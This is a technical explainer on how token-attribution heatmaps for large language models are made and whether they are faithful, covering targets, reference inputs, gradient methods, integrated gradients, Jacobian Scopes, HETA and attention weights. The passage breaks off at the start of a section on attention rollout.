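# Heatmap attribution for large language models: how the highlights are made and whether they are faithful

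## What a prompt heatmap is and what must be decided before making one

A prompt heatmap is a copy of a language model's prompt with each word coloured by how much it contributed to the model's output. Strong colour marks a large contribution and white marks none. Engineers use these maps to look for the part of a prompt that caused a wrong answer, and researchers use them to study what a model draws on when it answers. The maps are also called saliency maps, and dividing credit for an output among parts of the input is called input attribution. Two people can get quite different maps from the same prompt and model, because most methods require the user to make several decisions first.

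### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the path from there to an output. The model looks up each token in a table and gets its embedding, a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In the attention part of a layer, each position takes a weighted sum of information from its own and all earlier positions and adds the result to its own list; the weights depend on what the lists contain. A second part of the layer, the feedforward block, then updates each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns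 the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

Suppose a model answers "negative" to the prompt "The film offers very little positive. Sentiment:". Its vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 4.0 for "negative", 2.8 for "positive" and 1.0 for "mixed" (all numbers in this example are invented). Softmax converts these to probabilities of 74%, 22% and 4%. The gap of 1.2 between the top two logits makes "negative" e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable as "positive".

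The model computes its answer from the list of numbers at the colon. The word "little" is several positions earlier and can affect that list only through attention, which carries information forward gradually over many layers and mixes it with other information. Because of this mixing, we can't read the contribution of "little" directly from the list, so we have to define "contribution" before we can compute it.

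One common ingredient is the gradient: for each number in each embedding, how fast the output would rise if that number went up by a tiny amount. An attribution score is the end product of whichever method one uses. *Token attribution*, in the definition of *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), yields one score per input position for a single prediction, with a sign if the method separates tokens that pushed the prediction up from tokens that pushed it down. Colour the text by these scores and the result is a heatmap. Here is an invented one for the film prompt, treating every word and punctuation mark as one token:

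| Token | The | film | offers | very | little | positive | . | Sentiment | : |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Colour | white | faint red | white | faint red | medium red | medium red | white | deep red | deep red |

Most readers will find this disappointing. The words that make the review negative are there, but the label "Sentiment:" outshines them.

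### Convincing maps and faithful maps

A reader's disappointment with a map is a poor guide to whether the map is right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For example, if a badly trained model answers "negative" to any prompt ending in "Sentiment:", a map with "little" in bright red would look sensible but be wrong. The faithful map would put all its colour on "Sentiment:", even though it would look broken to a reader.

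A heatmap can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users who learn to trust the nicer-looking maps make better decisions, even though no map reflects how the model reached its answer. In their more worrying example, a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

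From this they draw a rule that is hard to follow in practice, that human judgement of an explanation has no place in a test of its faithfulness. If people already knew how the model reached its answer, they wouldn't need the map. They also think perfect faithfulness is out of reach, since any explanation simplifies and will be wrong on some inputs. They call instead for judging how faithful an explanation is on particular models, tasks and kinds of input. That seems the right standard for heatmaps, which reduce a very large computation to one number per word.

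A faithful heatmap can still mislead a reader who takes it to answer a different question. The table above may correctly show what raised the logit of "negative", but most readers want to know something else. The label scores high because it prompts the model to produce a sentiment word, whether positive or negative.

### The target

A heatmap's target is the quantity it explains. For a one-word answer, the target is usually the answer's probability, the logarithm of that probability, the answer's logit, or the difference between its logit and that of a rival answer.

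One reason to use probability is that it is what a user of the model would notice. But it shrinks large internal changes near 0 and 1 and exaggerates them in the middle. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Activation patching is a related technique in which researchers copy internal numbers from one run of a model into another and watch the output. The choice of measure can change which token stands out. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the effects of patching at different token positions in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. It found the last token of a sentence's subject more prominent under probability, with a prominence ratio of 4.33, compared with 1.22 under logit difference.

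Log-probabilities are practical for long outputs because they can be added across tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) sums them over all the output tokens to get a single target. However, log-probability barely changes when the model is nearly certain. Going from 99% to 99.9999% raises it by only about 0.01, as *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out, although the model's logits have to shift a great deal (with two possible answers, the gap between them grows by about 9.2). A log-probability map can therefore be almost blank if the model is already sure of its answer.

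The logit doesn't flatten in this way. It also shows which components push an answer down, an effect that can vanish after softmax because the answer's probability is already close to zero. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports both logits and probabilities partly for this reason. One objection to using the logit alone is that its gradient can change while the model's probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) of the input to every logit. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so every probability is unchanged for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, and g can be anything.

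In the film example, suppose someone altered the model to add 3 to every logit whenever the word "film" is present. The model's behaviour would not change. Yet a map made by removing words one at a time and measuring the logit of "negative" would now give "film" a score of 3.2 instead of 0.2, the highest of any word. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered an image classifier in this way. The heatmap from the logits, which should have picked out a football, changed radically, while the classifier's outputs and the heatmap computed after softmax did not change. Both demonstrations concern image models that someone altered on purpose, and Srinivas and Fleuret remark that logit gradients in ordinary models look surprisingly orderly. Still, there is little reason to accept the risk when using the difference between two logits removes it by cancelling whatever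 was added to both.

The difference also asks a better question. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, start from the observation that a model choosing a word settles many things at once, such as its part of speech, tense and meaning, and that an ordinary map lumps together the evidence for all of them. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary map mostly lights up the word just before the gap, "from", which explains why a verb in "-ing" follows. Ask why "barking" instead of "crying", and "dog" lights up. Ask why "barking" instead of "walking", and it is "stop". They call the actual output the target and the rejected one the foil. If q(y | x) is the model's output for token y given input x, and x without token i is x₋ᵢ, their contrastive score for removing token i is

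Sᵢ = [q(target | x) − q(target | x₋ᵢ)] − [q(foil | x) − q(foil | x₋ᵢ)]

which is just the ordinary score for the target minus the ordinary score for the foil. Applied to the film prompt, with "positive" as the foil:

| Token | The | film | offers | very | little | positive | . | Sentiment | : |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "negative" | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
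| Score for "positive" | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Difference | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | −0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Colour of difference | white | white | white | faint red | deep red | medium blue | white | white | white |

The model is the same in both maps, but the label is now white because it helps both answers equally. "Little" now has the strongest highlight. The word "positive" has changed sign because, although it raises the logit of "negative" a little, presumably by making sentiment words more likely in general, it raises the logit of "positive" more.

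Yin and Neubig compared contrastive maps with ordinary ones on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, both long since superseded. Their first test used pairs of sentences in which one known word settles the grammar, as "teenagers" settles that "themselves" and not "herself" must follow. Contrastive maps generally ranked the decisive word higher. This matches what a linguist expects, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's rule it counts towards plausibility. In a second test, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. They were right 61.4% of the time with no map, 63.1% with an ordinary map made by removing words, and 64.6% with the contrastive version. The share of maps they called useful rose much more, from 46.5% for ordinary maps to 64.9% for contrastive ones.

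Results from newer models add some support. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines failures of small open Qwen3 models on standard benchmarks and explains the logit gap between the wrong token and a right one. In one case, the prompt forbade commas, but the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote one. The word "commas" in the instruction counted against writing a comma in the 4-billion-parameter model's heatmap, but not in the smallest model's. Most of the failures analysed on three of the four benchmarks left a visible sign in the heatmap, but many on mathematics problems did not.

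A contrastive target requires someone to choose a foil. Tan and colleagues accepted a foil only if substituting it for the wrong token let the model recover and the logit gap exceeded 1 (odds of about 2.7 to 1). Depending on the benchmark, 17% to 41% of failures had a qualifying pair. A logit difference also doesn't show how much of the effect comes from each token. The 1.6 for "little" combines 0.9 in favour of "negative" and 0.7 against "positive", which is visible only when both rows are shown. The logit difference is still the best default for a prompt with a short list of possible answers, like the sentiment example, but log-probability is safer for open-ended text with no obvious rival.

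### The reference input

The contribution of 1.6 from "little" is relative to some version of the prompt that lacks "little", called the reference input or baseline. Some methods guarantee completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the difference in the target between the prompt and the reference. The invented differences above sum to 1.2, the full gap between the two logits, so under a complete method "negative" and "positive" must have equal logits on the reference.

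To score a word by removing it, we must decide what, if anything, to put in its place. Plain deletion is the most obvious choice, and it leaves the model with ordinary text. But it also shifts every later word forward and can reverse the meaning. Deleting "little" from "the film offers very little positive" leaves "the film offers very positive", so the score for "little" measures the difference between a bad review and a garbled good one. Deleting "very" leaves the review as bad as before, so "very" scores close to zero.

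Yin and Neubig remove a token by replacing its embedding with a zero vector, which keeps the other words in position. Zero is not always a neutral reference, however. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that classify handwritten digits identically and differ only in the numbers that represent black and white. A popular method called integrated gradients produced different maps for the two networks when the reference was all zeros, but not when it was a black image. In text, no actual token has an embedding of all zeros, so a sentence containing one is out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in the model's training data. The change in the model's output then reflects both the unfamiliar input and the missing word.

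A special token is at least one the model saw in training. Models trained to fill in blanks have a mask token, but those trained only to continue text usually don't, so people use another special token instead. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) overwrites the words under study with the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks where a text stops. This keeps positions fixed and uses a trained embedding, but a run of end-of-sequence tokens in mid-sentence is hardly normal input either. The method also overwrites only chosen tokens, and any token left unchanged gets a score of exactly zero. Someone mapping the film prompt could therefore keep "Sentiment:" unchanged to remove the label's colour without using a foil.

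Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid picking a stand-in. They ask how probable the response would be if the token at one position were unknown, and average over every token in the vocabulary that might have stood there, weighting each by how well it fits the words on both sides. The score is

A = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

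This is the cleanest of these definitions because implausible replacements hardly count. But if the surrounding words make a token easy to predict, the average consists almost entirely of the original prompt, so the ratio is close to 1 and the score is close to zero. For example, not many words fit in "offers very ___ positive". If most of the weight fell on "little" and "few", then "little" would score low, even though the review's meaning depends on it. The score measures how much information the word adds to the other words, which is a reasonable thing to want to know, but not what deletion measures.

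No reference input is neutral, so a heatmap should be reported with the one it used. Before drawing conclusions, it is worth checking whether the highlighted words change when parts of the prompt are deleted instead of replaced with the end-of-sequence token.

### Tokens, words or sentences

Tokens are the model's units and often awkward for people, since one long word may consist of three of them and a long prompt of thousands. The usual remedy is to add up the scores. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, describe a tool that sums token scores into words, sentences or paragraphs and rescales the colours to match. For the film prompt the sums look like this:

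| Phrase | Target "negative" | Target "negative rather than positive" |
|---|---|---|
| The film offers | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| very little positive | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| . | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Sentiment: | 3.2 | 0.1 |

In the right-hand column, the whole phrase "very little positive" is red, and the blue on "positive" is no longer visible. Grouping the three words makes it easier to see which part of the review determined the output, since they work together. But it also hides the only sign that the model may be reacting to the bare word "positive". Splitting the phrase into "very little" (1.8) and "positive" (−0.7) would keep that sign visible. It is therefore useful to look at the individual tokens at least once before grouping them.

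Summing also favours long segments. Forty tokens with a score of 0.05 each add up to 2.0, which is more than the score of "little" alone. Tenney and colleagues warn that long segments also draw more attention than their scores warrant, though this caused little trouble in their informal trials. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for length, but then a long paragraph with a single decisive word gets a low score.

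### Sign and colour

Some methods give scores with no sign. A token's gradient is a list of numbers, and one way to reduce it to a single score is to measure its overall size, which is never negative. Yin and Neubig left such scores out of their study with the students partly because they show no direction. Other methods give signed scores, and the user has to decide whether to keep the signs. In the contrastive film map, dropping them would paint "positive" red with a strength of 0.7, and a reader would naturally take it as evidence for the answer "negative". Absolute values are useful when the question is only which words the model is sensitive to. They also can't cancel when summed, so "very little positive" would come to 2.5 instead of 1.1. Signed scores are better for asking why the model gave the answer it did.

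Someone must then choose which scores appear deep red. Tan and colleagues divide all scores by the largest absolute value in the prompt, so every map uses the full range of colour. They leave special tokens, such as the invisible one that opens the text, out of this step and show them in grey, because these tokens often receive very large scores regardless of the prompt. If an opening token scored 20 and set the scale, "little", at 1.6, would get 8% of full colour and the whole review would look white. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* also excludes punctuation and formatting marks from the attribution, which makes the map easier to read but may hide cases where the model does rely on a mark such as a colon.

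When each map is scaled to its own maximum, a map of tiny scores looks as vivid as a map of large ones. If every number in the contrastive table were a hundred times smaller, the heatmap would be identical. Liang and colleagues use a fixed scale for one example, with colours reaching full strength at plus or minus 2.5 in natural-log units. A fixed scale makes two maps comparable but hides differences between scores beyond the cap. With either scale, printing the largest score next to the map is easy and prevents the worst misreadings.

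### What access each method needs

All these choices depend on what the user can access from the model. Tenney and colleagues note that most people who write prompts see only the input and output text. They can still remove a word, run the prompt many times and count how often the answer changes, but the counts are imprecise. If the model answers "negative" in about 74 of 100 runs, chance will shift that count by 4 or so from one batch to the next, so the counts will not show the effect of a word that changes the true probability by 2 points.

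Output probabilities make the counting unnecessary. They are enough for methods that remove or replace words, including the averaging method of Shilpika and colleagues, who point out that the probabilities are easy to get when the model runs on one's own machine rather than through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. These methods need the probability of a particular answer. If the target is a contrast between answers, they also need the probability of an answer the model did not give.

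Methods that use gradients, or that trace a prediction back through the layers, can score every token of a long prompt in one or a few passes, whereas removing words one by one takes a separate run for each. But these methods need the model's weights and the numbers that pass between its layers. This is why Tan and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, worked with open models. They used ones below 8 billion parameters because their computing power was limited. Outsiders can't make this kind of map for a model that a company offers only through its own website.

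## Making a heatmap from gradients

The quickest way to make a heatmap, for anyone with access to the model's weights, is to compute the gradient of the target with respect to each token's embedding. A forward pass runs the model on the prompt and computes the target. A backward pass then works back through the layers and computes the gradients for all the tokens at once. Training a neural network requires the same calculation, so standard software already includes it.

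The idea comes from image classifiers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but for small changes to a given image it behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. A colour pixel has three values, each with its own gradient, and Simonyan and colleagues used the largest gradient in absolute value as the pixel's score.

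### From a list of numbers to one score

For text, this last step matters more, because an embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers. Write xₜ for the embedding of token t, F for the target and gₜ for the gradient of F with respect to xₜ, which is a list as long as the embedding. Plain gradient saliency scores the token by the length of this list (its L2 norm):

scoreₜ = ‖gₜ‖ = √(gₜ₁² + gₜ₂² + …)

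Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) show in *Jacobian Scopes* that this length is proportional to the largest change in the target that a small nudge of a fixed size to the embedding could cause. The score has no sign, and the most effective nudge may not point toward any actual word.

Input times gradient brings in the embedding itself. Multiply each number in the embedding by its gradient and add up the products:

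scoreₜ = xₜ₁gₜ₁ + xₜ₂gₜ₂ + …

Multiplying each value in a token's embedding by its gradient and summing the products estimates how far the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the target kept changing at its current rate. The method therefore implicitly uses an all-zero reference input, even though the user never chose one. Some researchers, including Liu and colleagues, take the length of the vector of products instead of the sum, which discards the sign.

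These choices can reorder the words. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and the target is the logit of "negative" minus the logit of "positive" for the film review from the previous section (all numbers invented):

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Sum of products | Length of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| little | (0.5, −1.0) | (2.0, −0.6) | 2.09 | 1.6 | 1.17 |
| positive | (1.0, 0.5) | (−1.2, 1.0) | 1.56 | −0.7 | 1.30 |

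The gradient has a larger norm for "little", but the vector of input-gradient products has a larger norm for "positive". Only the sum of the products shows that "positive" counted against the answer. Describing a heatmap as "input times gradient" is therefore incomplete without stating how each token's products were combined into one score.

### When the gradient is zero

Both methods look at the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the prompt, and this can make them miss the most important words. Take the function

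f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

and think of x₁ and x₂ as the strength of two damning phrases in a review, with f as the model's confidence that the review is negative. Either phrase at full strength is enough to bring the confidence to its maximum of 1. When both are at full strength, at (1, 1), the sum is 2, and a tiny change to either input leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are zero, and so is input times gradient. The heatmap is blank, although the two phrases are the only evidence. Removing one phrase at a time gives zeros as well, because the other phrase is still sufficient.

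Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with this kind of saturation. Their method moves in a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With (0, 0) as the reference, the point a fraction α of the way to (1, 1) is (α, α), where the inputs sum to 2α. Each gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5, when the output reaches its maximum, and 0 afterwards. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5 along the path, and each input changes by 1, so each phrase scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which equals the change in output from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

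Integrated gradients always has this completeness property if F is reasonably smooth, for the same reason that adding up the slope along a path gives the total climb. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* points out that completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful; here, a score of 0.5 means half the change in output. For text, the property still holds if we add up the scores within each token's embedding, but not if we take the length of the vector they form.

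An even split seems obviously right here, but other cases are less clear. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂), with (0, 0) as the reference and (1, 3) as the input. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the whole line. Shapley values, which switch the inputs on one at a time and average over every possible order, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. They prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to inputs with identical roles and values, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) shows that each of four sets of conditions singles out the method. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.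 The proofs are a good reason to prefer integrated gradients to similar methods, but they can't show that a straight line is a sensible path through a language model's inputs.

### What goes wrong on text

Integrated gradients was useful for analyzing early text models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question needs. It highlighted "how many" in questions that need a number, as expected. But it also highlighted "charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no answer, which showed that the classifier had learned an accidental pattern.

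In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

With one step and a reference of all zeros, this is input times gradient. Too few steps break completeness. In the example with two phrases, 5 steps give each phrase 0.4, for a total of 0.8 instead of 1, while 21 steps give 0.95. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was so nonlinear. This error is easy to catch by comparing the sum of the scores with the actual difference in the target. If the two disagree, more steps are needed.

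A poor reference input is harder to notice because the scores still sum to the change in output. If the reference in the same example is (0.5, 0), the phrases score 0.17 and 0.33, for the correct total of 0.5, but the second phrase seems twice as important as the first. If the reference is (1, 0), both score zero because the output was already 1. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended embeddings of all zeros, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. Here too, making a second map with a different reference shows which highlights depend on that choice.

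The straight line also passes through points that don't correspond to real text. The midpoint between zero and the embedding of "little" usually isn't the embedding of any word, whereas the midpoint between a black image and a photograph is still a photograph, only darker. The scores therefore average the model's behaviour over many inputs unlike those it was trained on. Liu and colleagues examined the gradients along this line in LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, using a prompt in which the word "Columbia" leads the model to predict that a person is "liberal". Very near the zero reference, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, falling off roughly exponentially with position. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to give the first few tokens a lot of attention regardless of what those tokens are. Further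 along the line, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The finished map highlighted early tokens so strongly that it obscured "Columbia", which stood out in the plain gradient map.

Strong colour on the opening tokens or on function words, with the content words faint, is a sign of this fault. Plotting the size of the gradients at several points along the line will reveal it, but adding up the scores won't, since a map can be complete and still have the fault.

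This demonstration covers one prompt and comes from researchers proposing an alternative, who did not use the most favourable version of integrated gradients. They used 20 steps, set every token to zero in the reference, and scored each token by the length of its attribution vector, so positive and negative contributions within a token could not cancel. In their translation example, Sundararajan and colleagues left the start and end markers unchanged in the reference. Doing the same with the opening token of a prompt might reduce the concentration of attribution at the start.

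Integration also requires more computation. Plain gradient saliency and input times gradient take one forward and one backward pass. Integrated gradients with m steps takes m of each, plus one more forward pass at the reference to check completeness. For one short translation prompt on a workstation graphics card, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 for the backward pass. At that speed, a plain gradient map takes about a tenth of a second, 20 steps take about 2 seconds, and 300 steps take about 29, though processing several points together shortens this.

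### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues keep the single backward pass and change what it measures. Let y be the list of numbers at the last position after the final layer, and W the matrix that turns y into logits, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The Jacobian Jₜ is a table of how fast each number in y changes with each number in the embedding of token t. A Jacobian Scope picks a direction v and scores each token by how strongly it can move y in that direction:

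scoreₜ = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

The Semantic Scope sets v to the row of W for a chosen output token. That row times y is the token's logit, so this is the same as plain gradient saliency. The Temperature Scope sets v to the direction of y. Lengthening y without changing its direction multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which makes the probabilities more sharply peaked, so this map shows which tokens control the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts made of numbers, where the prediction is spread over nearby values.

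The Fisher Scope is the most interesting for ordinary text. It uses the direction in which a small movement of y changes the output probabilities p the most. This direction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix

F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. The motivation is that in tasks like translation, many next words may be acceptable, and a map of one word's logit depends on an arbitrary choice among them.

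If only two answers have any real probability, p and 1 − p, the matrix simplifies to p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₂)(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ, where w₁ and w₂ are their rows of W. Its leading direction is w₁ − w₂, so the Fisher Scope ranks tokens by the gradient of the logit difference between the two answers. For the film review, where "negative" and "positive" share 96% of the probability, it should give nearly the same ranking as a contrastive gradient map (see the previous section) without anyone having to choose a foil. Its scores have no sign, however, so they would not show which answer a word favoured.

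Liu and colleagues tested the Scopes on six small open models with two tasks, predicting the last word of a story passage and translating German to English. They blanked the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The best Scope significantly beat the better of integrated gradients and input times gradient in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, but many of the margins were small. On the story passages, the Fisher Scope scored 1.32 against 1.28 for input times gradient with LLaMA-3.2 1B (higher is better), while the Temperature Scope scored 1.55 against 1.39 with Qwen2.5 3B. The Scopes also had a slight advantage because the comparison used the best of three Scopes but the best of only two older methods. On translation with Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients won by 1.34 to 1.20.

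Some of the gaps in score depend on how the test blanks a token. When Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with zeros, using Gemma-3 1B on story passages, the Fisher Scope scored 1.67 and integrated gradients scored 0.69. When they used padding tokens instead, the scores were 0.80 and 0.81. On the LLaMA models, the Scopes kept their advantage with padding tokens. The results are good evidence that one backward pass is often enough, but weaker evidence for any particular Scope.

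### Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, take the opposite approach and add more computation. Their starting point is that a gradient can be zero where the target is still about to change. For example, x² has a gradient of zero at x = 0 but a second derivative of 2, which shows that the function curves upwards on both sides. The table of all such second derivatives is the Hessian. HETA combines it with two other measurements:

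scoreᵢ = Mᵢ × (β Sᵢ + γ Iᵢ)

Mᵢ is the share of the information reaching the output position through attention that comes from token i. Sᵢ measures curvature. The full Hessian is too large to compute, so the method estimates Sᵢ from the Hessian's products with random lists of +1s and −1s. Iᵢ measures the difference between the model's output probabilities with and without token i, using KL divergence. Pramanik and colleagues set β and γ to 0.5. All the parts are non-negative, so the scores have no sign.

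Curvature may not solve the problem that motivates it. One of the paper's examples is a function that stays at zero until x₁ + x₂ exceeds 2. The function is flat around (0, 0), so its gradient and second derivative are both zero there. HETA also fails on the example with two damning phrases. At (1, 1) the curvature is zero, and masking either phrase leaves the output at 1, so HETA scores both phrases zero, whereas integrated gradients gives them 0.5 each.

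The reported results are nevertheless strong. Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four open models, from Qwen2.5 3B to Llama-3.1 70B. On one benchmark with GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, HETA scored 10.3 and integrated gradients 1.87 on a measure of how much the output shifts when the input is disturbed in line with the attribution scores. On a more conventional deletion measure with the same model and benchmark, HETA led by only 0.60 to 0.52. Replacing the Hessian with squared gradients lowered the deletion score from 0.61 to 0.52, which is the most direct evidence that curvature helps. But curvature doesn't work well alone. In a separate test, the error was 0.108 when the curvature and masking terms had equal weights, 0.179 without the curvature term and 0.254 without the masking term.

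Some of the numbers published for HETA are implausible. One test puts an irrelevant story before a science passage that contains the answer, then subtracts the share of attribution on the story from the share on the words needed for the answer. The shares sum to 1, so the result can't exceed 1, yet the paper reports 5.10 for HETA on Llama-3.1 70B. The running times are also hard to believe. The paper gives 455 seconds for 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens, and the same figure for prompts of 1,024 tokens. HETA runs the model again for each masked token, so 455 seconds would leave less than a millisecond for each run of a 6-billion-parameter model, even before computing any curvature. The single A100 graphics card used in the experiments is far too slow for that. Pramanik and colleagues' results are not a strong enough reason to choose HETA over simpler methods until someone else reproduces them.

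### Choosing a method and reporting the settings

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Signed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| Input times gradient, summed | 1 | 1 | yes | only if the model is linear |
| Integrated gradients, summed | m + 1 | m | yes | yes, with enough steps |
| Jacobian Scopes | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| HETA | at least 1 per token | several per token | no | no |

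Gradient methods suit open models and long prompts. For a first look, gradient length and the Fisher Scope take little enough compute to try on every prompt. Both can miss evidence that the prompt repeats, so a faintly highlighted word may still matter. If the sign matters, or if the scores need to add up to the change in output from a reference input, integrated gradients is worth the extra passes, provided that the map stays similar with a second reference input. For a short prompt, it is often simpler to remove words and measure how the output changes, which avoids running the model on points between word embeddings.

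Reproducing a gradient map requires knowing the model, the target, how each token's list of numbers was combined into one score, and any tokens left out of the colouring. Integrated gradients also require the reference input, the number of steps and the completeness error. A caption for the film review might read: "Logit of 'negative' minus logit of 'positive'; integrated gradients, summed within each token; end-of-sequence reference with the opening token unchanged; 100 steps; scores sum to within 2% of the difference in target."

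## Making a heatmap by tracing the prediction through the network

Tracing methods use the numbers the model computed on the prompt to follow the prediction back through the layers to the input tokens, whereas gradient methods estimate how the output would change if the embeddings changed slightly. The simplest tracing method is to read off the model's attention weights.

### Attention weights

In the attention part of a layer, the model computes three lists of numbers at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it compares that position's query q with the key kᵢ of every position up to and including its own, and turns the results into weights:

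aᵢ = softmax(q · kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … The weights look like a ready-made heatmap. They are positive and sum to 1, and the model computes them anyway, so the map costs nothing. If the colon at the end of "The film offers very little positive. Sentiment:" puts a weight of 0.4 on "little", it is tempting to say that "little" accounts for 40% of the answer.

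An attention weight alone doesn't show how much a token contributes to the output, because the weight is multiplied by a value. A weight of 0.8 on a value of 0.1 adds 0.08 to the output, while a weight of 0.2 on a value of 2 adds 0.4. Attention weights also have no sign and aren't tied to a particular answer, so the heatmap for the answer "negative" is identical to the one for "positive".

In 2019, researchers disagreed about how much these gaps matter. Their experiments used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, with attention added only near the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of removing each word, and found mostly weak correlations. When they shuffled the weights among the words, the output often barely changed. They also searched for very different weights that left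 the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. They argued that if two very different heatmaps go with the same answer, neither can be the reason for it.

Serrano and Smith (*Is Attention Interpretable?*, 2019) removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and compared the effect with that of removing a random weight. The largest weight usually mattered more, but removing it seldom changed the classifier's decision. They then removed weights one after another until the decision changed. This often took more removals when they went from the largest weight to the smallest than when they used gradients to set the order. They concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

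Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so it might never produce weights chosen by hand for a single input. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to match the original's predictions using different attention weights. They then put each set of weights into a much simpler model that processes each word separately. This model did better with the original weights than with equal weights or weights from the newly trained networks. On some of the datasets, networks with equal weights on every word did about as well as networks with learned attention, so experiments on those datasets could not show much about whether attention explains predictions.

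The reply is a convincing argument against the idea that attention weights are arbitrary. It is a weaker defense of using them as a heatmap, since Serrano and Smith had shown that a weight's size is a poor guide to its effect on the prediction.

Attention weights are also harder to interpret in large language models. Llama-3.2 1B has 16 layers with 32 attention heads each (a head is one of several copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side), so the final position alone has 512 sets of weights. In later layers, the position of "little" also holds information from the words before it, so the weight on that position no longer measures attention to "little" alone.

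### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to account for this mixing. Average each layer's weights over its heads and put them in a table A with one row per position. Rollout multiplies the tables of successive layers:

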